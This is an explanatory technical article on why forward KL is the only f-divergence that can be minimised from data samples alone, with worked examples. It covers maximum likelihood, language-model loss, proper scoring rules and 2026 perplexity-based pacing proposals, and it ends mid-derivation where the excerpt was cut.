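# Which divergences can be minimised from samples alone

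## What does it take to compare a model with its data?

A generative model is a program that produces new examples of some kind of thing, such as sentences or photographs, after training on a large collection of real ones. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution, and training moves that distribution closer to the one the real examples come from. Statisticians measure how close two distributions are with a divergence, a number that is zero when they agree and usually positive when they differ. The best known of the many divergences is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which dates from 1951.

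The choice of divergence depends partly on which errors matter most, since different divergences rank imperfect models differently. It also depends on what the developer has, which is usually a set of examples. Nobody has a formula for the true probability of an English sentence or a photograph of a dog, and many divergences seem to need one. Forward KL, which is KL measured from the data to the model, can be minimised without one, and standard language model pre-training does this.

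### Distributions, samples and averages

A distribution gives every possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. When outcomes vary continuously, as a person's exact height does, any single value has probability zero, so mathematicians instead use a density, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. Sums then become integrals, and little else changes. A sample is one outcome drawn at random from the distribution. A corpus of web text is roughly a very large set of samples from the distribution of what people write online.

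Let p be the target distribution, usually that of the data, and q the model. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ, which in a neural network are the weights. Changing θ changes q but not p. In *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) describe the task as finding the θ that minimises some discrepancy between p and q, given a finite set of independent samples from an unknown p. They add that because p is unknown, the discrepancy has to be one that can be estimated efficiently from samples.

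Samples can be used to estimate averages. The expectation of a quantity g under p, written E_p[g], is the sum of p(x)·g(x) over all outcomes x, so likely outcomes count for more. Computing that sum directly requires the value of p(x) at every x, but estimating it requires only samples from p and a way to work out g at each sampled point. For example, a clerk can estimate the average length of a word in a newspaper by picking a thousand words at random and averaging their lengths, without knowing how probable any word is. Common words are picked more often, so they already count for more in the average.

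Such an estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated draws equals the true value. A single estimate still has some error, and the average squared error (the variance) falls as 1/M with M independent samples. Cutting the typical error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples.

### The f-divergences

Most of the familiar divergences compare p and q through one quantity, the density ratio t(x) = p(x)/q(x), which is how much likelier x is under the data than under the model. Take three possible outcomes, A, B and C, with

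p = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and q = (0.25, 0.25, 0.5).

The ratios are 2, 1.6 and 0.2. The model assigns A half the probability it should have and C five times the probability it should have. Multiplying q by t at each outcome gives the data distribution, so the ratios fully describe the model's errors.

An f-divergence runs the ratio through a function f and averages the result over the model's distribution:

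D_f(p‖q) = E_q[f(p/q)] = Σ q(x)·f(p(x)/q(x)).

The function has to be convex (its graph never bends downwards) and has to satisfy f(1) = 0. These conditions ensure that D_f is never negative when q is positive wherever p is. In that case, the average of t under q is 1, because Σ q·(p/q) = Σ p = 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so D_f is at least f(1), which is zero. Morimoto, Csiszár, and Ali and Silvey arrived at this family of divergences independently, as Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) note in *Information Measures*.

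The same fact makes f slightly ambiguous. Adding any multiple of t − 1 to f adds zero to the average, so (t − 1)² and t² − 1 both give the chi-squared divergence. The six divergences that matter most here, with natural logarithms and the contribution of each outcome in the example, are these:

| Divergence | f(t) | As a sum | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(p‖q) | t log t | Σ p log(p/q) | 0.347 | 0.188 | −0.161 | 0.374 |
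| Reverse KL, KL(q‖p) | −log t | Σ q log(q/p) | −0.173 | −0.118 | 0.805 | 0.514 |
| χ²(p‖q) | (t − 1)² | Σ p²/q − 1 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.320 | 0.66 |
| χ²(q‖p) | (t − 1)²/t | Σ q²/p − 1 | 0.125 | 0.056 | 1.600 | 1.78 |
| Squared Hellinger, H² | (√t − 1)² | Σ (√p − √q)² | 0.043 | 0.018 | 0.153 | 0.213 |
| Total variation, TV | ½\|t − 1\| | ½ Σ \|p − q\| | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.200 | 0.40 |

Total variation is the easiest to interpret because it is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. Here that event is "A or B", which has probability 0.9 under the data and 0.5 under the model. The KL divergence and chi-squared have two rows each because their values change when p and q are swapped, while H² and TV are symmetric.

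The totals are on different scales, so comparing 0.66 with 0.40 is meaningless. Comparing how they change is more useful. Suppose C becomes even rarer in the data, with probability 0.01, and B's probability rises to 0.49. Total variation then rises from 0.40 to 0.49, and forward KL from 0.374 to 0.637. χ²(q‖p) rises much more, from 1.78 to 24.25, because its sum divides by p(C). A divergence can be infinite when a denominator reaches zero. Forward KL is infinite if the model gives probability zero to something that occurs in the data, and reverse KL is infinite if the model produces something the data never contain.

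Conventions vary enough to cause mistakes. Some authors halve H², and *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences* (Rubenstein, Bousquet and colleagues, 2019) writes D_f(Q‖P) with the ratio inverted. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016), whose table of f's is widely used, prints the chi-squared formula with p in the denominator beside the function (u − 1)², which puts q in the denominator. On the example above, the formula gives 1.78 and the function gives 0.66.

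Not every divergence belongs to the family. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, and a Bregman divergence measures the gap between a convex function and its tangent.

### Four kinds of access

With three outcomes and both distributions written down, all six totals are a minute's arithmetic. Real problems offer less. Rubenstein and colleagues put the main difficulty simply: computing an f-divergence takes the densities of both distributions, or else their ratio. Whether anyone has those depends on four separate abilities:

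- drawing samples from p
- computing p(x) at a chosen x
- drawing samples from q
- computing q(x) at a chosen x

Nowozin and colleagues list sampling from a model and computing its probabilities as different operations, and many systems support only one.

A text corpus gives samples from p but not their probabilities under p. Counting cannot recover these probabilities, because almost any twenty-word sentence occurs once in the corpus or not at all, so its frequency is no guide to its probability. The developer also cannot draw more samples from the same source.

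An autoregressive language model can both generate strings and compute their probabilities. It builds a string one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a distribution over possible next tokens. The probability of the string is the product of those next-token probabilities, including the probability of stopping at the end. If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and then stops with probability 0.5, the string has probability 0.045. The product needs no further correction because the probabilities at each step add up to 1.

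Most networks have no such built-in guarantee. A network can easily output a positive number for every x, but those numbers must be divided by their total over all possible x, the normalising constant, to form a distribution. For images that total is an integral over thousands of dimensions, and Lai and colleagues describe avoiding it as the motive for many of the families of generative model. Normalising flows, one such family, turn simple noise into data through invertible steps. A developer can therefore run a data point backwards, look up the density of the noise it came from, and correct for how much the steps stretch or squeeze volume. *Estimating Complex Densities using Two-Stage Normalizing Flows* (2026) gives the resulting exact formula for log q(x).

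Other models don't provide a q(x) that can be evaluated. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator turns random numbers into an image in one pass through a network. The output has a density in principle, but computing it means finding every input that could have led to a given region of images. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, call such models implicit and call models that come with a log-likelihood prescribed. They point out that scientists in climate research, population genetics and ecology have long worked with implicit models, since a simulator is often the most natural way to write down what they know.

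In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's outputs with a reward R(x) and usually adds a penalty, of strength β, for straying from the initial model q₀. The best possible model under that objective is a target distribution p(x) proportional to q₀(x)·exp(R(x)/β), and the post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) gives a short derivation. Anyone who can run q₀ and the reward can compute p(x) at a given x, up to the normalising constant, but has no stock of samples from p. This is the opposite of training on a text corpus, which provides samples from the target but not their probabilities.

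A teacher model, which a developer uses to train a smaller student, can provide both samples and their probabilities. If the teacher is autoregressive and the developer can see its probabilities, they can draw as many strings as the budget allows and compute p(x) under the teacher and q(x) under the student for each one. If the teacher's interface returns only text, the developer has only samples, as with a corpus, but can draw more of them.

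| What the developer has | Samples | Value at a chosen x |
|---|---|---|
| Text corpus, as p | yes, a fixed stock | no |
| Reward function and initial model, as p | none to start with | yes, up to the normalising constant |
| Teacher model with open probabilities, as p | yes | yes |
| Autoregressive model, as q | yes | yes |
| GAN image generator, as q | yes | no |

Even with full access to two language models, we can't compute the KL between them exactly by adding up its terms, because the models define probabilities over infinitely many strings. The usual method, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) analyse in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, is to draw M strings from p and average log(p(x)/q(x)). This estimate is unbiased and its variance falls as 1/M, but it can be negative even though the true KL never is.

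The three-outcome example has the same problem. Ten samples with four As, three Bs and three Cs give an estimate of −0.065, while the true forward KL is 0.374. An estimate from a single sample has a standard deviation of about 0.67, so an estimate from a hundred samples still has a typical error of about 0.07.

Estimation gets harder when the distributions are close. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, estimated reverse KL between two bell curves of width 1 whose centres lie 0.1 apart, where the true value is 0.005. Averaging −log t over samples from q is unbiased, but the standard deviation of each term is 20 times the true value, so getting within about 10% takes some 40,000 samples. Because t averages 1 under q, Schulman could average t − 1 − log t instead, which has the same expectation. Every term is then non-negative, and the standard deviation falls to 1.42 times the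 true value, so about 200 samples give the same accuracy. However, this estimator needs p(x) and q(x) at every sampled point.

A divergence is hard to estimate when we have samples from both distributions but can't evaluate either density. Rubenstein and colleagues report that the error of estimates built on the densities or their ratio shrinks only as N^(−1/d), for N samples in d dimensions, unless the densities are sufficiently smooth. At that rate, halving the error in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many samples, and even a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 dimensions. Estimating the divergence without first estimating the densities does not avoid the problem in general, because a lower bound of the same order has been proven for a large subfamily, the α-divergences.

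### Measuring a divergence and shrinking it

Training is a more modest task than measurement. A developer who wants to improve q has to know which changes to θ make the divergence smaller, and any part of the divergence that does not depend on q can go. For forward KL the split is clean:

KL(p‖q) = E_p[log p(x)] − E_p[log q(x)].

The first term depends only on the data. It is the negative of the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the data are. The second term, including its minus sign, is the cross-entropy, the average of −log q(x) over the data. In the example the entropy is 0.943 and the cross-entropy is 1.317, and their difference is the 0.374 in the table. A second model that gives each outcome probability 1/3 has a cross-entropy of 1.099, which is 0.218 lower. Its forward KL is lower by the same amount, because the entropy cancels when the two models are compared. The comparison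 therefore doesn't require knowing the entropy, and maximum likelihood training relies on the same cancellation.

According to *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (2025), this cancellation between two models is specific to KL. For any other f-divergence, even the difference between two models' scores depends on an estimate of p.

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed cross-entropy loss, or equivalently perplexity, as a shared yardstick for AI developers. It also released OpenAI's own figures for 13 models, all measured on one fixed set of held-out data from the company's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by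 about 0.156 a year since. Because the data stay the same, their entropy is the same for every model, so each drop in loss estimates an equal drop in forward KL. The loss figures don't show how far the newest model still is from the data, because that would also require the entropy of OpenAI's code, which they don't include.

Reverse KL is E_q[log q(x)] − E_q[log p(x)]. The second term contains log p, but it can't be dropped, because it is averaged over the model's own outputs, which change with θ. Chi-squared, χ²(p‖q) = E_p[p(x)/q(x)] − 1, uses an average over the data, but evaluating that average directly requires the value of p(x) at every data point, which the samples don't provide.

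When p and q are positive on the same outcomes, any f-divergence can be written either as an average of f(t) over q or as an average of f(t)/t over p, where t = p/q. For a developer with a text corpus and an autoregressive model, the corpus supplies samples for the average over p, but not the ratio t at each sample. So for each divergence, the developer must settle which distribution the samples come from and what must be known at each one.

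## Why is a set of data samples enough for forward KL?

Forward KL is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the data, H(p), and samples are enough because only the cross-entropy depends on the model:

KL(p‖q) = −H(p) − E_p[log q(x)].

Whichever θ gives the lowest cross-entropy therefore also gives the lowest forward KL. A developer with N data points can estimate the cross-entropy as

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log q(xᵢ),

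and p(x) appears nowhere in the formula. In the three-outcome example, training can lower the cross-entropy from 1.317 to 0.943, the entropy, and forward KL is then zero.

### A correct gradient from any batch

Neural networks learn by small steps. At each step the developer draws a batch of data points, computes the gradient of the loss (how fast it changes as each parameter changes), and moves θ a little way downhill. For forward KL the gradient is

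∇θ KL(p‖q) = −E_p[∇θ log q(x)].

The gradient can move inside the average over p because p does not depend on θ. For each data point x, −∇θ log q(x) is then an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. Averaging these estimates over a batch of any size keeps the result unbiased, and a larger batch makes it less noisy.

Suppose the model for A, B and C has three parameters, one score per outcome, and turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total (the softmax function). The gradient of −log q(x) with respect to the scores is then the model's probabilities, with 1 subtracted at the outcome that occurred:

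| Outcome drawn | How often | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Weighted average | | −0.25 | −0.15 | 0.40 |

The bottom row equals q − p, the exact gradient of forward KL. A gradient descent step raises the scores of A and B and lowers the score of C, as it should. The developer can compute each of the first three rows from just the outcome drawn and the model's probabilities. The developer doesn't need to know the "How often" column, because averaging over the draws already weights each row by how often its outcome appears. For example, A appears in half of the draws.

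The same argument applies to models that predict one thing from another, such as a label from a photograph. The lecture slides *KL for ML* show that pairs (x, y) are enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected forward KL, even though nobody can evaluate the true p(y|x). Many standard losses follow from this. If the model's prediction for y is a bell curve of fixed width, −log q(y|x) is the squared error of the curve's mean times a constant, plus another constant, so ordinary least-squares regression also minimises forward KL.

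### Maximum likelihood

This procedure is maximum likelihood estimation, which Ronald Fisher developed between 1912 and 1922. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the whole data set, which is the product of the q(xᵢ) when the data points are independent. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by −N gives L(θ), so the model with the highest likelihood has the lowest loss.

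A sequence of ten observations contains five As, four Bs and one C. The original model, which gives A and B probability 0.25 each and C 0.5, gives this sequence a probability of 1 in 524,288. A model that gives every outcome 1/3 gives it 1 in 59,049, and the true distribution gives it 1 in 12,500. The average negative log-likelihoods per observation, using natural logarithms, are 1.317, 1.099 and 0.943 respectively.

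Real samples rarely match p exactly. Given a sample of four As, three Bs and three Cs, maximum likelihood produces the model (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), whose forward KL from the true distribution is 0.117. The sample gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient under p only when the data points are fresh. Once θ has adapted to a data point, training on it again pulls the model towards the frequencies in the data set, which only approximate p. A large enough network could give each of N distinct training documents probability 1/N and everything else zero. It would then have the lowest possible training loss but be useless as a model. Developers therefore judge a model by its loss on held-out data, which it never trained on.

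### What the model has to provide

Minimising forward KL from samples requires that the developer can compute log q(x) at each data point and that the values of q add up to 1.

Without the second requirement, the loss can fall even though the model has learned nothing about the data. Doubling all three of the model's probabilities, to 0.5, 0.5 and 1, lowers the average of −log q(x) by log 2, from 1.317 to 0.624. This is below the entropy, which is impossible for a normalised distribution. A network that outputs unnormalised scores could keep lowering its loss this way indefinitely, so such models need either the normalising constant or a different objective.

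**Next-token prediction.** Language models meet both requirements by multiplying next-token probabilities (the chain rule of probability). The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log q(x) = −Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Each factor is a softmax over a vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, which a computer can normalise by addition. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the loss for the next token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Averaging this loss over every token gives the cross-entropy per token, also called log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity. For example, a string whose three tokens and stop signal had probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5 has a total loss of 1.609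 + 0.693 + 0.105 + 0.693 = 3.10, or 0.775 per token, which is a perplexity of 2.17.

Dividing the total by log 2 gives 4.5 bits, about the length to which a compression program could shrink the string using the model's predictions. *Quantifying LLM Base Model Quality through Compression*, a blog post, scores language models by the compression rate they achieve this way. Measured in bits, the entropy is the shortest average length that any compressor could reach, and forward KL is the average number of extra bits needed when q is used to compress data from p.

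Running x backwards through a normalising flow gives log q(x) exactly. For example, if the flow doubles the noise and adds 1, a data point at 3 came from noise at 1. If the noise follows a standard bell curve, its density at 1 is 0.242. Doubling spreads the same probability over twice the length, so q(3) is 0.121. With many dimensions, the correction for stretching is the determinant of a large matrix, which is slow to compute in general, so designers use only steps whose determinant is quick to compute.

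**Variational autoencoders (VAEs).** A VAE draws a hidden variable z from a simple distribution and generates x from z. The probability q(x) is an average over every z that might have produced x, and this average usually has too many terms to compute. Sampling a few values of z gives an unbiased estimate of q(x), but the loss uses log q(x), and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average.

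A VAE accepts the error and makes it small. A second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution r(z|x) over the hidden values likely to lie behind x, and training minimises

E_r[log r(z|x) − log q(x, z)] ≥ −log q(x).

The gap between the two sides is KL(r(z|x)‖q(z|x)), the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of z given x. Suppose z is a fair coin and the model gives x probability 0.8 after heads and 0.2 after tails. Then q(x) is 0.5 and the true loss is 0.693. An encoder that assigns equal probability to heads and tails gives a bound of 0.916. An encoder that gives heads its true probability given x, 0.8, gives a bound of exactly 0.693.

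The developer can estimate the bound and its gradient without bias from data points and draws of z, so samples from p are still enough. But the bound is only an upper limit on the cross-entropy. In the coin example, the bound drops by 0.223 while q stays the same, so a smaller value doesn't prove that one VAE fits the data better than another.

A diffusion model, the basis of many image generators, learns to undo the gradual addition of noise to a picture. The noisy versions serve as z, and the encoder is the noising process itself, which is fixed. The bound on forward KL then splits into one term per noise level. Each term compares two bell curves and reduces to a weighted squared error in predicting the noise. A training step needs one picture, one random noise level and one draw of noise. Many developers drop the weights because the pictures look better without them, so they no longer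 minimise exactly that bound.

### How far is the model from the data?

Training doesn't require knowing H(p) and doesn't determine its value. Cross-entropy can't be lower than H(p), so the best model's loss on enough held-out data gives an upper bound on H(p), but the loss gives no lower bound. With continuous data, entropy can be negative, so even the sign of the loss is uninformative. For example, a uniform distribution over an interval of length 0.1 has an entropy of −2.30 nats, and changing the units of measurement shifts the entropy and the loss by the same amount.

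Researchers sometimes estimate a floor on the loss by fitting a curve to the losses of models of different sizes and finding where it flattens. The fit published with DeepMind's Chinchilla model in 2022 put this "irreducible loss" at 1.69 per token. This figure is the limit for one kind of model trained in one way, and the entropy of the text may be lower.

OpenAI's record of its pretraining losses shows how much a loss curve can reveal even without knowing its floor, the entropy of the data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. At 0.7, the geometric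 mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is about one half.

A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove a fifth of the remaining forward KL if the entropy of OpenAI's code were 0.6 per token, but only a twentieth if the entropy were 0.3. At the recent pace that Cotra and colleagues fitted, the drop would take about seven weeks in either case, and the curve would look the same.

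Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki lists the unknown perplexity floor among the proposal's difficulties. They are not very worried about this, because they favour slowing down now wherever the floor is.

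Comparing models from different developers is harder than comparing one developer's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. The entropy of the text cancels from the difference between two models' losses only if both are tested on the same text. Curves measured on different held-out sets have different lowest possible losses, so the gap between them depends on both the quality of the models and the difficulty of the text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

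Even on the same text, a model's average loss per token depends on how it splits the text into tokens. If two models each have a total loss of 130 on a page, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.72. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes the perplexity of Anthropic's models look lower. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead removes this distortion.

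### When forward KL is infinite

Infinity is the only value of forward KL that a developer can recognise without knowing the entropy. Each outcome contributes p(x)·log(p(x)/q(x)), which grows without limit, but slowly, as q(x) approaches zero while p(x) stays positive. In the three-outcome example, C has probability 0.1 in the data. It contributes 0.23 if the model gives it probability 0.01, 1.15 if the model gives it one in a million, and infinity only if the model gives it zero.

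A small sample can miss the infinite loss of a model that gives C zero probability. Ten draws contain no C about 35% of the time, and the model's estimated loss is then finite and may be low. If C appears even once, the estimate is infinite, however well the model fits the other draws.

Early language models constantly had this problem because they estimated probabilities by counting short word sequences in a corpus, which gave any new sequence probability zero. Their builders had to explicitly move a little probability to unseen sequences. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so modern networks avoid the problem unless someone designs them to assign zero probability. Larsen and colleagues use such a model as an objection to limits on perplexity, since a model that never outputs the letter "Z" would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

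Image generators can have infinite forward KL. If a GAN turns 100 random numbers into a 64 by 64 colour picture, its outputs lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a 12,288-dimensional space, with one dimension for each colour value of each pixel. Almost every real photograph lies at least slightly off that surface, where the model's density is zero, so the model's forward KL is infinite even if its pictures look perfect. Adding a small amount of random noise to each output pixel makes the density positive everywhere.

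## Is forward KL the only f-divergence with this property?

Yes, forward KL and its constant multiples are the only f-divergences with this property, as long as training averages a loss over individual data points. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* proves this in a few lines by working out the gradient of an arbitrary f-divergence. An older argument from statistics is longer but covers more kinds of loss.

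### The gradient of an f-divergence

In the sum Σ q(x)·f(t), the model appears twice, as q(x) and inside the ratio t = p(x)/q(x). Differentiating both with respect to θ gives

∇θ D_f(p‖q) = Σ ∇θ q(x)·[f(t) − t·f′(t)],

where f′ is the derivative of f. Since ∇θ q = q·∇θ log q and q = p/t, the same gradient is an average over the data:

∇θ D_f(p‖q) = E_p[w(t)·∇θ log q(x)], with w(t) = f(t)/t − f′(t).

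So for every f-divergence, the training step multiplies the gradient of log q(x) at each data point x by a weight, and only the weight depends on f. Gradient descent raises the probability of x when the weight is negative and lowers it when the weight is positive.

But the weight usually depends on t. For squared Hellinger it is −1/√t, after we drop a term that averages to zero. Suppose the next data point is A, and the model gives it probability 0.25. The weight should be −0.71 if A's true probability is 0.5, and −5 if its true probability is 0.01. The data point and the model are the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell which weight to use.

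To avoid this, the weight must be the same constant c for every t. Setting f(t)/t − f′(t) = c and dividing by t gives (f(t)/t)′ = −c/t, which integrates to f(t) = −c·t log t + k·t. The condition f(1) = 0 makes k zero, and convexity means c can't be positive. That leaves only nonnegative multiples of t log t, which give forward KL up to scale.

This is slightly too strict, because a developer can leave out a term without computing it if the term always averages to zero. The post notes one such term but then solves the equation without it. If w(t) contains b/t, that part contributes

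E_p[(b/t)·∇θ log q(x)] = b·Σ q(x)·∇θ log q(x) = b·Σ ∇θ q(x) = 0,

because the model's probabilities always add up to 1. (This needs p to be positive wherever q is.) The equation should therefore be f(t)/t − f′(t) = c + b/t. Its solutions are f(t) = −c·t log t + b·(1 − t), and 1 − t averages to zero under q, so the extra freedom adds no new divergence. No other function of t can be left out in this way. The average of w(t)·∇θ log q(x) over the data equals Σ t·w(t)·∇θ q(x), and the only general restriction on the changes in q is that they sum to zero. The sum can vanish for every such change only if t·w(t) is the same at every outcome.

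With the 1/t terms dropped, these are the weights for the six divergences, and their values in the three-outcome example:

| Divergence | Weight on ∇θ log q(x) | A (t = 2) | B (t = 1.6) | C (t = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | −(log t)/t | −0.35 | −0.29 | 8.05 |
| χ²(p‖q) | −t | −2 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| χ²(q‖p) | 2/t² | 0.50 | 0.78 | 50 |
| Squared Hellinger, H² | −1/√t | −0.71 | −0.79 | −2.24 |
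| Total variation, TV | 1/t if t < 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the model again has one softmax score per outcome, the average H² gradient for the scores of A, B and C is −0.130, −0.093 and 0.223. As with forward KL, gradient descent raises A and B and lowers C, which the model already produces too often. C falls even though its weight of −2.24 raises its probability whenever it turns up in the data, because it turns up in only one draw in ten and the steps that raise A and B push it down.

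Minimising TV takes less information than the table suggests. The factor 1/t appears only because we average over the data. If we average over the model's samples instead, the weight is 1 where q(x) is larger than p(x) and 0 elsewhere. A developer therefore needs to know only which density is larger at each sample, but a corpus doesn't provide even that.

### What a data average can express

The gradient proof covers only estimates that multiply ∇θ log q(x) by a function of the ratio. A more elaborate loss could, for example, use the probabilities that the model gives to outcomes that didn't occur. To rule out such losses as well, we can use a property that all averages share.

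Suppose half of a corpus comes from one source and half from another. The average loss on the whole corpus is then halfway between the average losses on the two halves. The same is true of the difference between two models' losses. If a divergence equals such an average loss plus a term that depends only on p, that term cancels when we compare two models, so the difference between their divergences must also be halfway between its values on the two halves.

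The squared Hellinger distance, H², does not have this property. Suppose one source contains only heads and another only tails, and we compare a model that gives heads probability 0.9 with a model of a fair coin. The 0.9 model's H² is 0.483 lower than the fair model's on heads alone and 0.782 higher on tails alone. If a loss averaged over data points could reproduce these differences, the 0.9 model would be 0.149 higher on an equal mixture of the two sources, which is the average of the two differences. It is actually 0.211 higher, so no such loss can reproduce the H² comparison. Under forward KL, the 0.9 model is 0.588 lower on heads, 1.609 higher on tails and 0.511 higher on the mixture, which is exactly the average.

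### Proper scoring rules

Meteorologists and statisticians studied losses of this kind in the 1950s because they needed a fair way to score forecasts. A scoring rule S(q, x) assigns a penalty to the forecast q when the outcome is x. It is proper if a forecaster who believes the true distribution is p minimises their expected penalty by reporting p. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one in 1950 (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). John McCarthy first stated the general idea clearly in 1956.

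Any loss whose data average equals an f-divergence plus a term in p alone is a proper scoring rule, since the f-divergence is lowest when q = p. The log loss, −log q(x), is one example. The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, adds up the squared differences between the forecast and a list with 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. For the model (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), it is 0.875 when A or B occurs and 0.375 when C occurs, which averages 0.825 under the data. The true distribution would average 0.58. The difference, 0.245, is Σ(p − q)², and a developer could reduce it using data samples alone.

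The log loss and the Brier score share a simple geometry. Under the log loss, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.25 has a penalty of 1.386 if it rains and 0.288 if it stays dry. The average penalty rises in a straight line from 0.288 to 1.386 as the true probability of rain goes from 0 to 1. For a forecaster who always reports the true probability, the average penalty is the entropy, which forms an arch from 0 at both ends to a peak of 0.693 in the middle. The line touches the arch at a probability of 0.25, at a height of 0.562, and lies above it everywhere else. When the true probability is 0.5, the line is at 0.837 and the arch is at 0.693, and the gap of 0.144 is the forward KL.

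Every proper scoring rule has this geometry. For a fixed forecast, the average penalty is a straight line in p (or a flat surface, with more than two outcomes) because it is an average. The lowest achievable penalty is the lower edge of all these lines, and the lower edge of a set of straight lines can only bend downwards. If we turn the arch upside down, it becomes a convex function G, and the gap is

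D_G(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − ∇G(q)·(p − q).

This is a Bregman divergence, the vertical distance at p between a convex function G and its tangent at q. Choosing G = Σ p log p gives forward KL, and G = Σ p² gives Σ(p − q)². Savage and McCarthy worked out the correspondence between proper scoring rules and convex functions for finite sets of outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery extended it to general outcome spaces in 2007. Where G has a corner, it has several tangents at the same point, and the theorem allows any of them.

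### Divergences that need no smoothing

Jana and Basu (2019), in *A characterization of all single-integral, non-kernel divergence estimators*, reached Bregman divergences from a practical problem with continuous data. A list of people's heights has gaps between the values, whereas the density of heights is a smooth curve. To minimise H² on such data, statisticians first have to estimate that curve, often by placing a bump on each data point and adding them up. The result depends on how wide the bumps are. In Jana and Basu's simulations, wide bumps pushed the answer towards maximum likelihood, and very narrow ones made the estimated curve spiky and the fitting slow.

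They asked which divergences avoid this step. They considered divergences that are a single integral with a part that depends on p, a part that depends on q, and a mixed part. Data points can replace p in the mixed part if it has the form p(x)·N(q(x)), for some function N, because its integral is then the average of N(q(x)) over the data. The mixed part of H² is √p·√q, which doesn't fit. The divergences that do fit have the form

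D(p, q) = ∫ [B₁(p) − B₂(q) − (p − q)·B₃(q)] dx.

Jana and Basu use the fact that a divergence must be zero when p = q. For a uniform density of height u on an interval of length 1/u, this requires B₁(u) = B₂(u), so the two functions are the same.

The function B₃ must then be the derivative of B₁, up to a constant. To see why, let q have height u on one interval and height v on another of equal length, and let p be slightly lower than q on the first and higher by the same amount on the second. If B₃ were exactly the derivative, D would be a Bregman divergence and would shrink with the square of the change. An error in B₃ adds a term that shrinks only in proportion to the change. If the error differs between u and v, we can choose which interval p is lower on so that this term is negative. For a small enough change, it outweighs the rest and makes D negative, which a divergence can't be. The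 error must therefore be a constant, which adds nothing to D because p − q integrates to zero. Given that B₁ is smooth and strictly convex, every divergence of this form is a Bregman divergence.

The proof also gives the training loss. Writing B for B₁, the developer minimises

−(1/N) Σ B′(q(xᵢ)) + ∫ [q·B′(q) − B(q)] dx.

For forward KL, B(u) = u log u, and the bracket reduces to q. Its integral is 1 for every normalised model, so only the log loss remains. For B(u) = u², the bracket is q², and the developer must compute or estimate its integral over all x. Jana and Basu acknowledge that this integral can be hard to compute.

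### Where the two families meet

An f-divergence that can be minimised from samples alone must also be a Bregman divergence. Jiao and colleagues proved that the only divergences in both families are multiples of forward KL. Imre Csiszár had proved a version of this in 1991 for five or more outcomes, and later authors had covered three or more. Jiao and colleagues' proof works for two or more outcomes and uses only elementary calculus.

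It is enough to consider distributions that give positive probability to just two outcomes. Let p and q now stand for the probabilities that the two distributions give to one of these outcomes. If the same divergence belongs to both families, there is a convex function h such that

h(p) − h(q) − h′(q)·(p − q) = q·f(p/q) + (1 − q)·f((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Differentiating with respect to p leaves

h′(p) − h′(q) = f′(p/q) − f′((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

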